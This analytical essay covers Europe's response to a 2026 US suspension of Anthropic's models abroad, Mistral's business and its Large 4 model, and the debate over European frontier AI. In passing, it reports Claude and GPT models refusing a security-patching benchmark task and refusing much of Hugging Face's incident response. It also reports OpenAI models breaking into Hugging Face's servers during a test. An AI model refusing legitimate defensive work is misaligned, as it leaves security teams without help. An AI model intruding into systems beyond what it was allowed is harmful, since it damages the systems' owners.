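The sums are small. Installing the chatbot should cost about €700,000, or 70 cents per civil servant. The €655 million would have covered about two weeks of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026. Zeta reported that the head of France's main business lobby called the government's investments "in line with France's very limited means".

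There is no good evidence yet that any buyer signed a large contract because of the suspension. Few contracts have a public price. As of the end of May, the main one in France for Mistral's technology was worth up to €140 million over four years, according to ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus* (2026). It serves a group of buyers around the state-owned Caisse des Dépôts and predates the suspension. Mistral puts its collaboration with the Saudi company HUMAIN "in the hundreds of millions of Euros", but that figure covers infrastructure and model development as well as sales.

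Large companies had spread their risk before June. At a Paris trade fair the week after the order, executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and ChapsVision said they already used American, Chinese and European models (Marchandon, in *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*). Siemens uses DeepSeek and Qwen alongside Western models. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* found that such companies want a mix of models and that few want to use only European ones. Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's CNRS, told Raconteur that most European businesses still put adoption, productivity and performance ahead of sovereignty.

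European banks were already locked out of Anthropic's earlier Mythos model in May, before any export order, despite weeks of requests for access (Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out*, 2026). In July the European Central Bank gave them four months to plan for AI-enabled cyberattacks (Canepa's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*). The suspension pushed foreign banks to look for more suppliers, according to *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*. When Mistral opened its Munich office in September, it promised banks AI that could not be shut off from overseas, but it had no new product for them (IT Finanzmagazin's *Mistral eröffnet Hub in München*, 2026).

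European leaders also tried to regain access to the American models. At the G7 summit on 17 June, President Macron led talks on giving "trusted partners" access to the best models (Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said Europe needs those models and should also build its own capabilities (PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*).

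### From a kill switch to many suppliers

The argument from the suspension to Mensch's forecast is that a state can switch off its companies' models abroad, so foreign buyers want a substitute, and because they buy one, no company can dominate worldwide.

The United States has switched off two models, though its legal right to do so is doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the export-control bureau issued opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests the bureau lacked this power in June. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued, but a court can take months to rule, and Anthropic obeyed the order the same evening.

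A European customer with two American AI suppliers is still exposed to one government. Buying from OpenAI would protect the customer if Washington were targeting only Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) suggested that the order may have had more to do with the company than with foreign use of AI. The government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist earlier in the year, after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. However, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The public waited about two weeks for that model. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal".

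The next cutoff could also be easier to order. In June, American customers lost access to Fable 5 too, which gave Washington a reason to settle quickly. If the labs find a way to check users' nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and few American voters would notice.

Buyers who wanted a substitute in June could switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro with little loss of general capability, since it was less than a point behind Fable 5 on Epoch's index, but they would remain just as dependent on Washington. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6 was about 11 points behind Fable 5, and Mistral Medium 3.5 was 20 points behind, or about 17 months of progress at the usual rate. In security, where governments had most to lose, Anthropic said no model matched Mythos 5. Mistral's next large model did especially well on cybersecurity tests, according to Netzwoche's *Mistrals neues KI-Modell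 ist riesig, glänzt in Cybersecurity* (2026), but Mistral did not announce it until October.

With a gap that size, many buyers will sensibly accept the risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that an American model is worth $12 million a year more to a bank than the best model it could run itself. If a cutoff costs the bank $5 million and happens once every two years on average, the expected loss is $2.5 million a year, so the bank is still $9.5 million a year better off with the American model.

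The bank might also pay $1 million a year to keep a second model tested and ready. If this reduces the damage from a cutoff to $1 million, the expected loss falls to $500,000 a year. The bank then saves $1 million a year after paying for the backup, so it should buy both. The American lab keeps nearly all the work, and the second supplier gets a fee for standing by. Siemens and Renault's mix of suppliers could turn into roughly this arrangement.

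For an army, though, losing a model during a war could do more damage than years of better performance could offset. Mensch's argument is strongest for such customers, but they account for a small part of AI spending.

Owning the model also matters more than the supplier's nationality. A German company that uses a model on Mistral's servers depends on the French government much as it would depend on Washington if it used Anthropic's. If it runs downloaded weights on its own machines, neither government can easily stop it. Mensch's advice to own the technology is therefore sounder than a general preference for European suppliers.

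The suspension doesn't seem to have hurt the leaders' sales much. Both companies' revenue grew by about half in the third quarter, which began on the day Fable 5 came back. Those totals don't separate foreign customers from American ones, so some European customers may have left unnoticed. But growth that fast would be surprising if many of them had decided that American AI was too risky.

Washington also wants other countries to buy American AI. In July 2025 President Trump told the Commerce Department, which later suspended the models, to set up a program to export complete packages of American AI. Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chips and AI, includes Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel and, since February, India. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, said in Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) that unilateral control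 might increase US leverage for a while but later lead allies to depend less on American AI. A written guarantee for allies would ease much of that worry and weaken Mensch's argument.

American companies can also sell assurance that customers will keep their access to AI models. Microsoft agreed to put Mistral's models on Azure Local, its software for customers' own machines, and its president, Brad Smith, promised "continuous and assured access" (SiliconANGLE). Some of the money that Europeans spend on protection from Washington will therefore go to Microsoft.

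### States that keep foreign models out

A government can also block foreign models from its own market. China requires companies to pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models there. Anthropic itself refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. So, strictly speaking, no American lab could have dominated the whole world even before June 2026.

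Democracies have done it as well, usually for narrower reasons. Italy's data-protection authority kept ChatGPT out of the country for about four weeks in 2023 and acted against DeepSeek in 2025. The EU has had much broader powers since 2 August 2026. Its AI Act now lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For Anthropic, 3% of annualized third-quarter revenue would be about $2 billion.

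Europe would find the fine easier to use than the ban. If the Commission shut out the two leading labs, European companies would lose the models they complained about losing in June. China could exclude American models with less disruption because it has strong ones of its own. The threat of a ban will become more credible if European models improve or if Europeans grow comfortable with Chinese ones.

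The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* points out that the EU's proposed rules for reducing technological dependence resemble measures long recommended against China, but now target the United States. The proposals are fairly mild so far. By Nolan's account, only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard, and the other 90% would be open to all suppliers.

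### Blocs and open markets

If more states did what China has done, the world could split into blocs, each with its own leading supplier. Mensch's forecast would then come true because no company would dominate worldwide, but customers could have less choice than they do now.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Suppose that America, Europe and China spend equal amounts on AI, and each buys everything from a single home supplier. Each supplier has a third of the world market, so the worldwide score is 3 × 33.3², or about 3,300. The worldwide score is the same if the three companies compete everywhere and each has a third of the sales in every region.

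The difference appears only within each region. With blocs, each region scores 10,000, and a customer who dislikes the price or the terms has no other supplier. In the open market, each region scores 3,300 and the customer has two other suppliers. Cheap models can hold down a leader's prices only where customers may legally use them, so a bloc also removes much of the price pressure that Mensch expects from free models.

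In late 2026 the world is only partly divided into AI blocs. China is nearly a separate bloc as a buyer of closed models, but its open-weight models run in Siemens's systems and on German hosts' servers. Europe buys from all sides. More American suspensions or rules against Chinese models would push Europe toward forming its own bloc. Open weights make separate blocs less likely, because no government can recall them.

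Mistral would be the obvious leader of a European bloc. Customers there would then depend on a single supplier in Paris for their AI, and Mensch's warning about leverage would apply to his own company unless it kept publishing the weights of its best models.

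## Mistral's own attempt to stay in the race

Mistral has to survive as a business in Europe whether or not the continent becomes a bloc. Mensch's forecast is much more convincing if a company outside the United States and China can keep paying for new models, and Mistral is the best-known candidate. It has record funding and a friendly government, so if it can't keep paying for them, few others could.

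### Money and customers

Mensch told the Financial Times in February 2026 that Mistral's annualized revenue had passed $400 million. His target for the end of the year is a billion, but reports disagree on whether that is in dollars or euros, and on whether it is revenue for the year or an annualized rate. The second difference matters more, because a company that grows steadily from a rate of $400 million in February to a rate of $1 billion in December takes in about $700 million during the year.

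About 40% of Mistral's revenue comes from outside Europe, including the United States, as Nolan reported in August. The company operates in 20 countries and has more than 125 corporate customers, including Airbus, ASML and the bank HSBC, according to w.media's *Mistral AI raises €3 billion in record European tech funding round* (2026). If those customers provided all of a €1 billion annual revenue target, each would pay up to €8 million a year on average. Mistral therefore depends on large contracts and would be hurt by losing a few of them.

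On 8 September, Mistral announced a €3 billion round led by Samsung Electronics that valued the company at more than €21 billion. Orrick (2026), Mistral's law firm, called it the largest equity round any European technology company had completed. A year earlier, investors had valued Mistral at €11.7 billion in a round led by ASML, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025).

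These sums are large for Europe but small for the AI industry. Mistral's target of €1 billion in annual revenue is about $1.16 billion at September's exchange rate. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, or about $185 million a day, so it made that much in a little over six days. Mistral's investors nevertheless valued the company at about 21 times its target, close to Anthropic's valuation at its listing of about 22 times actual annualized revenue, so they must expect Mistral to grow very fast.

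The new money will help pay for computing capacity. By June Mistral had committed €4 billion to data centers. A megawatt of AI data center costs very roughly $40 million, chips included, so €4 billion should buy a little over 100 megawatts. That is more than ten times the capacity Mistral used to train its latest large model, but the biggest American sites draw around a gigawatt each.

### Le Chonk

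Mistral released a preview of that model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October. Its nickname, Le Chonk, comes from internet slang for a very fat cat. Franzen (2026) explained in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that fans had spent the summer joking about an enormous, imaginary Mistral model.

Mistral's Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters and, like Moonshot's K3, is a mixture of experts. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that it uses 4 of its 128 experts for each token, plus one that is always on, so about 49 billion parameters are active at a time. At four bits per parameter, the weights take up about 525 gigabytes, less than a quarter of the memory in a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, while K3 needs more than half. Large 4 is therefore easier for customers to run on their own machines,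 and Mistral wants to sell models they can run that way.

Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centers. Franzen reported that training took roughly two months. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, called the 10-megawatt cluster "a fraction of what all the competitors use" (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*).

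Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, and labs usually get perhaps a third of that in practice. At that rate, 3,800 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in 60 days. That is about a quarter of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 but nearly three times its estimate for Moonshot's older Kimi K2.5. A shortage of compute therefore better explains why Mistral trails American labs than why it trails Chinese ones, though K3 is so big that Moonshot must have used far more compute to train it than it used for K2.5.

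Large 4 has a more restrictive license than Mistral's previous flagship, Large 3. Mistral published Large 3 under Apache 2.0, a standard license that lets anyone sell access to the model. Customers can modify Large 4 and use it commercially, but a company that offers it as a service needs a separate license from Mistral, as Maier pointed out. Melious, the German host that Ecosia moved to, couldn't sell access to Large 4 without Mistral's permission. Mensch's company therefore now limits the competition between hosts that keeps open models cheap.

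Large 4 does well in coding. Mistral reports a score of 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 40% for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The two models are effectively tied on a broader coding index from Artificial Analysis, where Large 4 uses 47% fewer tokens per task. Closed models are still well ahead. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench, and in blind comparisons with Large 4 on coding prompts, human graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5's answers 78% of the time.

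Stock also called Large 4 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but Mistral's own chart shows it scoring 51% on Artificial Analysis's security index, behind the open-weight models MiMo-V2.6-Pro from Xiaomi at 56% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57%. On one part of the index, in which a model must reproduce a real software flaw and then patch it, Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. As Maier argued, the result partly measures which models refuse.

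But a defender may not care about the distinction. In July, during a test, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Nolan reported that Hugging Face's staff asked Anthropic's Opus and Fable models to help them respond, but the models refused much of the work. The staff then switched to an open model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, which was the first to meet a clear demand for a capable model that does what a security team asks.

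The preview does less well in overall rankings. Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that it scored 38 on Artificial Analysis's general index, behind several Chinese open models but ahead of every other model from outside the United States and China. On 27 October Artificial Analysis revised the index so that 60% of the tests have private questions or secret answers. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an AI-written summary of an ActuIA article, reports that the preview fell to 25, level with Meta's Muse Spark Open. It also reports that eleven other models with open or promised weights lost 12 to 16 points, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58.

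One explanation, which Epoch also suspects, is that makers of open models had tuned them for the public tests. Another is that the new tests are harder in ways that hurt weaker models most. Either way, the old index probably made Mistral look closer to the leaders than it was.

The table uses figures for the new index from Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* page and its comparison with GPT-6 Astra. "Effort" is how much the model reasons before answering.

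| Model | Score | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 57 | $6.24 | 23.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 43 | $1.42 | 3.9 |
| Mistral Large 4, high effort | 26 | $2.06 | 20.0 |
| Mistral Large 4, medium effort | 23 | $1.41 | 14.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 5 | $1.04 | 4.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4 | $0.04 | 1.7 |

Astra at low effort scores 17 points higher than Mistral's Large 4 at high effort, costs about a third less per task and takes a fifth of the time. Large 4 is cheap per token, at $0.70 per million for input and $2.10 for output, but evidently needs many more tokens to finish a task. Customers who are happy to use an American company's model have little reason to choose Large 4.

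### "Only months" behind

Two days after the preview came out, Mensch told the radio station France Inter that Mistral was a few months from catching up with the American giants, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). He also called Large 4 a "technological leap". The second claim is fair, because Large 4 scores 26 on the new index, while Medium 3.5, Mistral's previous best model, scores 5.

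On the old index, Mistral's preview scored slightly below Qwen 3.8, which Alibaba had previewed in July, so Mistral was about three months behind Alibaba. The best Chinese models were themselves four to eight months behind the closed frontier. Adding the two lags puts Mistral roughly seven to eleven months behind the frontier, so "months behind" is accurate, but "a few months" understates the gap. This estimate doesn't show how long Mistral would need to catch up.

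Catching up is harder because the leaders keep moving. If Mistral were nine months behind and wanted to catch up in six, it would have to make 15 months' worth of progress in that time, two and a half times the leaders' pace.

Mistral has recently come close to that. In April, Medium 3.5 was about 16 months behind. If Large 4 was nine months behind in October, Mistral made about 13 months' progress in six, or slightly more than twice the leaders' pace. But this kind of gain is hard to repeat. Mensch told France Inter that Mistral had trained Large 4 with much more computing power, so another jump would need another big increase, which September's €3 billion might pay for once. Mistral would also have to find improvements the leaders had not already found.

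Large 4 is weak in areas where the leaders are improving quickly. Raschka (2026) broke its index score down by subject and found 40.6 out of 100 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. Mensch promised on France Inter that Mistral would get much better at mathematics in the coming months. But Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, which left Mistral further behind the leaders than when Mensch spoke.

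### A model for each factory

Mistral doesn't have to catch up if its customers need something else. Mensch argues that no one system can solve every problem, but he relies on a comparison between AI and people that is weaker than it looks. People specialize because a career is too short to master both tax law and metallurgy, but a lab can train one model on both.

Running costs are a better reason to use specialized models. Small 4 costs four cents a task and Large 4 about two dollars, so a company that repeats one simple job ten million times a year has good reason to train a small model to do it. But even if every factory needed its own model, a single lab such as Anthropic could in principle supply them all. Mensch is right that no single supplier will win only if customers also want to own their models and keep their data away from the lab that made them, which a closed provider can't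 offer.

Mistral sells this through its Forge product, and Mistral says it trained Large 4 in the same environment that Forge customers use.

Suppose Airbus, one of Mistral's customers, wants a model that reads defect reports from the assembly line and recommends a repair. (The task is invented.) It installs an open-weight model on its own machines, so its drawings never leave the company. It collects old reports and the repairs engineers chose, and sets some aside as a test. The model trains on the rest, first by imitating the engineers' choices and then by reinforcement learning, in which it tries new cases and gets feedback on each attempt. Once the model is in daily use, engineers check its mistakes and add them to the training data.

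Airbus handles 500,000 reports a year, and each wrong recommendation costs €40 in engineers' time. A general model gets 80% right, so its mistakes cost €4 million a year. The tailored model gets 92% right, so its mistakes cost €1.6 million. If the project costs €2 million and both models cost the same to run, the saving of €2.4 million a year repays it in ten months.

After six months, a new general model gets 90% right with no tailoring. Its mistakes would cost €2 million a year, so the tailored model now saves only €400,000 a year. Airbus has recovered €1.2 million of its €2 million, and the rest will take another two years.

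Airbus can also tailor a newer open model. It already has the data and the tests, so this might cost €1 million instead of €2 million. If the tailored model gets 96% right, it saves €1.2 million a year compared with the new general model and pays for itself in ten months.

The collection of reports and tests in this example outlasts the tuned model, which is soon out of date. Mensch is therefore right that a company can build something of its own that a rival can't rent. But Airbus could use the same reports and tests to tailor GLM or Qwen, so they don't tie the company to Mistral. Mistral has to win the work again with each generation of models, on the quality of its base model and the skill of its engineers.

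General models have overtaken specialized ones before. In 2023 Bloomberg trained a 50-billion-parameter model on ordinary text and its own archive of financial documents. GPT-4, released the same month as Bloomberg's model, beat that model's reported scores on most of the finance tests that outside researchers tried. Mistral also moved toward a general model in March 2026, when it merged its separate models for reasoning, images and coding into Small 4 so that "users no longer need to choose" (Mistral, 2026).

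Bloomberg's experience is only partly relevant to Airbus, though. GPT-4 could learn much of what those finance tests required from the public internet, but Airbus's defect reports are unpublished. A general model could still read the relevant reports when needed, since both GPT-6 Astra and Large 4 can take in a million tokens at once. That may be enough when the answer is written down, but it probably works less well when the answer lies in a pattern across thousands of cases that no engineer has described.

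Three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised Large 4's Terminal-Bench score from 28% to 41%, but its overall index score rose only from 25 to 26. Terminal-Bench counts for 10% of the index, so that gain alone would account for the whole rise. A company that wants one job done well could get a similar gain from weeks of narrow training, without waiting for the next general model.

General models also leave plenty of room for improvement. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first on *DAYJOB*, Surge AI's benchmark of tax work, but passed just 10.8% of attempts. A pass required meeting at least 95% of the marking criteria. Large 4 and Kimi K3 passed none. An accounting firm that tailored Large 4 would have to catch up with Claude before gaining any advantage over it.

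So general models are likely to keep taking over work that depends on public knowledge, while tailoring will probably remain worthwhile where the data is private, mistakes are expensive and the same task comes up constantly. This could be a decent business, since Menlo's figures leave about $18 billion a year for specialized applications and Mistral's €1 billion target is about 6% of that.

### Foreign suppliers and friends in government

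Mistral sells independence from American technology but needs that technology to build its models. All 3,800 chips in the cluster that trained Large 4 came from Nvidia. Nvidia is also a shareholder, as are the American venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed. Amazon, Microsoft and IBM have all offered Mistral's models through their clouds.

This dependence would cause harm more slowly than the kind Anthropic's customers discovered in June. If Washington stopped selling Nvidia chips to France, the chips already in Mistral's data centers would keep running, and so would every copy of Large 4 that customers had downloaded. Mistral also runs a European version of its service without relying on other digital providers. The damage would come a year or two later, when Mistral needed new chips for its next model. Customers would have time to prepare, but their supplier's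 models would still become outdated.

French public institutions support Mistral as both investors and customers. Bpifrance, the public investment bank, took part in the 2025 funding round. Caisse des Dépôts, which co-owns Bpifrance with the state, leads the group of buyers that signed a four-year contract for Mistral's technology. Mistral also has European public backing through the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission helped set up and which co-led the September round.

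Skeptics conclude that Mistral survives on politics. Several Chinese open models score higher than Large 4, and at least one is much cheaper. A customer who cared only about quality and price would choose one of those, as Ecosia did. LeMagIT (2026), in *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois*, considered the cost of running Large 4 its biggest flaw and wrote that the model couldn't rival Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Saillofest (2026), in *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*, found the publicity for the launch more spectacular than the technology.

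At a conference in California on 17 November, the moderator called Mistral "sort of a personal project of Macron's" and asked Mensch how it would do under Marine Le Pen, who leads the polls for April's presidential election. "We are not a personal project of Macron," Mensch replied, as eNCA reported. He said Macron had helped Mistral in the same way the American president promotes American technology, and that support for AI in Europe goes well beyond any one party.

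He has a point about the parties. Jordan Bardella, Le Pen's closest ally, was among the politicians who called for sovereign AI after the June suspension. A Le Pen government might want a different relationship with the EU, but it would have little reason to abandon France's only large AI lab.

The known public contracts are also too small to sustain Mistral. The Caisse des Dépôts contract is worth at most €35 million a year, or 3.5% of a €1 billion target, and the chatbot for civil servants brings in far less. In January Mensch estimated that worries about foreign dependence account for a quarter of the business, so Mistral would keep three-quarters of its revenue even if all of that business disappeared.

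But that estimate is his own, and politics can be hard to separate from commerce. A Saudi company that buys from Mistral to avoid depending entirely on Washington has a political reason, even though its purchase counts toward the 40% of revenue from outside Europe. A bank that asks for "business continuity", which Stock calls the top request from customers in regulated industries, is worried about what a government might do. If these concerns are political, Mistral's customers share them with Mensch, and they will remain a reason to buy whoever wins a French election.

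Mensch told the same conference that Mistral won't go public this year but is "definitely getting ready for it", and that Europe is the natural place to list. A listing would require Mistral to publish audited accounts, and investors could then see how much revenue it has and how much of that comes from governments.

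## Europe's dispute over building its own frontier models

On 12 May 2026, Mensch testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence. He roughly estimated that public bodies provide 20% of Mistral's software revenue, half of it from France. According to the official transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he also told the deputies that Europe had to invest hundreds of billions at once, that in two years it would be too late, and that otherwise "we will become a vassal state". Two months later, he told The Economist that one or two models would not dominate AI. This seems to conflict with his warning to the deputies, since Europe could hardly become a vassal if nobody dominated the market.

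### The testimony

Mensch thinks nearly all valuable digital services, including cloud computing, will soon depend on tokens, which data centers produce from electricity. By his figures, a gigawatt of capacity costs $50 billion over five years, or $10 billion a year, and brings in about $20 billion a year in sales, leaving half the revenue to pay for research. Electricity is only about a tenth of the cost, so if Europe just sold power to American data centers, 90% of the value would go elsewhere.

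Electricity is another reason for the two-year deadline. France has an average surplus of nearly 9 gigawatts, and Mensch expects the companies with the most capital to buy it within two years, before European demand develops. Anyone who comes later will have to wait for new power stations. He wanted governments to commit early to buying European AI, because a company with guaranteed customers can borrow money and build faster. Mistral's target is one gigawatt by 2029, which he called insufficient.

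Mensch gave inconsistent estimates of the market's size. Mistral spends the equivalent of 10% of its payroll on AI, and he said that if all of Europe did the same in three or four years, it would spend about €1 trillion a year. (The transcript has "trilliard", which strictly means 10²¹, and the Luxembourg magazine Paperjam reported a threatened trade deficit of €1 sextillion.) Later in the hearing he gave a figure of €8 trillion, based on 400 million people using €10,000 worth of computing each, but that comes to €4 trillion. He may have mixed up costs and sales, because by his figures a kilowatt of capacity costs about €10,000 a year and brings in €20,000.

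The larger estimates aren't credible. Mensch allowed one kilowatt per person, or 400 gigawatts for Europe within about five years. The EU now uses roughly 300 gigawatts of electricity on average for all purposes. The investment would come to 20 trillion, about as much as the EU produces in a year. A market of €1 trillion would need around 50 gigawatts and 2.5 trillion of investment, which is still enormous. Even this assumes that hospitals and builders will use AI as heavily as an AI company does. But Europe could spend a quarter as much and still have a serious trade problem if nearly all of the money went abroad.

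### Whether the warning fits the forecast

The two statements can be read as compatible. "No single winner" is a forecast about the world as a whole, where several strong labs could survive without any of them being European. Europe's share depends on what it invests.

The reading is logically consistent, and the testimony mostly supports it. Mensch warned the deputies that oligopolies would form, and an oligopoly can have more than two members. He also said that models at every lab, including Mistral and those in China, were getting better at finding software flaws at the same time. He expected a few companies to seize electricity and chips, saying, "The winner is the one who has the chips". So he could consistently expect there to be many good models even if a few companies owned the machines that run them.

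His reasons are harder to reconcile. In January he called the model layer free, but in May he counted on a 50% margin from selling tokens. When many hosts offer equally good models, competition should reduce that margin. The margin, and with it the profits he wants Europe to capture, will last only if computing capacity stays scarce or belongs to a few companies, which is the kind of concentration he hopes to prevent.

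Mensch also expects many suppliers to survive because states won't accept dependence on a foreign one. Yet he told the deputies that Europe needed to grasp the urgency and that he didn't see how it would. If he was right to doubt it, this political reason for his forecast is much weaker in Europe than he usually suggests.

Mensch doesn't seem to have explained how his argument that no single AI winner will emerge fits with the case for Europe building its own frontier models. He came closest in October, when he wrote, "Dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence." On that view, Europe could choose among many suppliers and still have no control over any of them.

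### The case for building

That sentence comes from "Build or surrender", an essay Mensch published on LinkedIn on 15 October. *Mistral-Chef* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out its argument. Europe built applications for the internet but left the platforms to others, and its companies now pay American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year. Mensch thinks AI could turn out worse because every model has an owner, while nobody owns the internet's basic protocols. Open-weight models help only partly. Europeans can download and inspect them, but those who don't help build them have no say in what comes out next, when, or under which license.

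Five days later he said on a talk show that building only applications would leave Europe with "leftovers" and a "big trade balance problem", as Constantin reported. Jarek Kutylowski, chief executive of the German translation company DeepL, agreed that Europe needs its own models. He gave the example of software engineering, where some of the money that companies used to pay engineers now goes to AI models. When a company buys American tokens instead of paying a salary in Munich, most of that money leaves the German economy rather than staying in it.

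Vincent Sitzmann, a researcher at MIT, argued in a reply to the essay, which 虎嗅网 summarized, that young researchers learn the underlying methods at frontier labs and later leave to found companies. He also argued that robots need the same infrastructure and knowledge as language models, so a region that gives up one gives up the other. Mistral fits his first point, since its founders came from the Paris offices of Google DeepMind and Meta. But it also shows that a foreign company's lab can train people who later start a European company.

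The same commentary compares a European model to Galileo, the satellite navigation system that Europe built even though America's GPS was free. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made GPS less accurate for civilians, and it could have done so again. Galileo was late and over budget, and it failed for several days in 2019, but Europe no longer has to accept whatever terms the United States sets for GPS. A European model could similarly be useful without being the best, because buyers could threaten to switch to it.

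If Europeans spent €50 billion a year on foreign models and a credible European alternative got them a 5% discount, they would save €2.5 billion a year, nearly as much as Mistral raised in September, even if they bought nothing from Mistral. (The spending and discount figures are invented.) But Chinese open-weight models already give buyers much of this bargaining power. Mistral adds the most where buyers can't use Chinese models or don't trust them, as in defense.

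Mistral AI had published a policy playbook in April, and its first proposals are much more modest than the testimony. They include an "AI Blue Card", a four-year work permit valid across the EU that officials would have to process in 15 working days. A new fund would support 500 doctoral students a year who split their time between a university and an AI company. EU programs would provide €100 million a year, and companies would match it. Mistral also wants 5% to 10% of public AI computing capacity set aside for students.

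Mistral also asks the EU to remove overlaps between its data, security and AI laws, and to let companies file reports through a single portal. These changes would be sensible even if Europe never built another large model. They would also help American companies operating in Europe, unless the EU restricted them to European firms. Mensch argued in May that heavy regulation favors big foreign companies because they can afford the lawyers.

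### The case for using other people's models

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, took the other side in her State of the Union address on 16 September. She said "we do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to draw the greatest value from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) called this a major shift from 2025, when European AI had been "essential to Europe's future independence". As recently as May, she had said that Europe had the "right conditions" to become a global leader in AI, according to *AI* (Szczepanski, 2026).

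The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) promised initiatives to apply AI where Europe has industry and data, in health, transport, food and farming, advanced manufacturing, and defense and space. Jim Hagemann Snabe, who advises the Commission on AI, argued the same month for concentrating on productivity. Max Junestrand, whose Swedish company Legora sells AI to lawyers and runs entirely on models it buys, called a competitive European frontier lab unrealistic. Junestrand has as large a commercial stake in the dispute as Mensch does.

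European companies' low use of AI is a good argument for putting adoption ahead of building frontier models. In 2025 only 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI, ranging from 42% in Denmark to 5.2% in Romania. Suppose the newest model would save a typical company €1 million a year, and a model from nine months earlier would save it €900,000. Among 100 companies, moving the 20 current users from the older model to the newest would save another €2 million a year. Persuading 20 more companies to start using the older model would save €18 million. For ordinary businesses, adoption probably matters more than having the latest model.

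The think tank Bruegel starts from a forecast much like Mensch's but reaches the opposite conclusion. It expects models to converge because computation is becoming more efficient and labs can't stop others from copying them. It therefore sees little sense in Europe obsessing over "a race nobody can dominate for long" and thinks Europe should put more effort into applications. The economic case for making a model is weak if capable ones will be cheap and plentiful. If the leading labs pull ahead instead, having a model becomes more valuable but also far harder to afford.

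Mensch's best reply is that suppliers can be unreliable even when there are many of them. Governments rarely restrict exports of ordinary commodities for fear of how buyers might use them, but Washington restricted exports of Anthropic's models for that reason in June. Mensch's case for building therefore depends more on security than on economics, although he spent much of his testimony on economics.

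### "Europe 2031" and Caudron's reply

A third group wants Europe to invest heavily in compute, even if it doesn't make the best models. "Europe 2031", published on 11 June, is a fictional account of the next five years by experts affiliated with MIT, Google DeepMind and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, among others. In it, a European civil servant fails to persuade her superiors to invest in AI. By 2031 the continent is poor and politically irrelevant, and the EU is close to breaking up. The US government suspended Anthropic's models the day after publication, and within days the scenario was one of the most discussed papers of the year.

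Its main remedy is to make Europe the best place to build data centers, with special zones and lighter rules. Europe would host the machines that American labs need and get guaranteed access to their models in return. The economist Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objected mainly to what Europe would give for that access, which she took to be "pretty much anything". In an October post, *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she had also attacked Anton Leicht's related idea of combining Europe's industrial strengths with American frontier models. She and Mensch both fear vassalage, but she sees it in the bargain that others propose as a way to avoid it.

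Jo Caudron, a Belgian writer on technology and geopolitics, responded to the scenario by calling on Europe to leave the race. *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* compares frontier models to a Ferrari in Paris, which is superb on a racetrack but no help to someone planning the city's transport. Caudron thinks last year's model will do for most tasks, and that Europe should run a "marathon" toward wide and useful adoption, partly with open-weight models. He argues that filling Europe with data centers that run on Nvidia chips and American models would only deepen its dependence, because American law would still apply to them.

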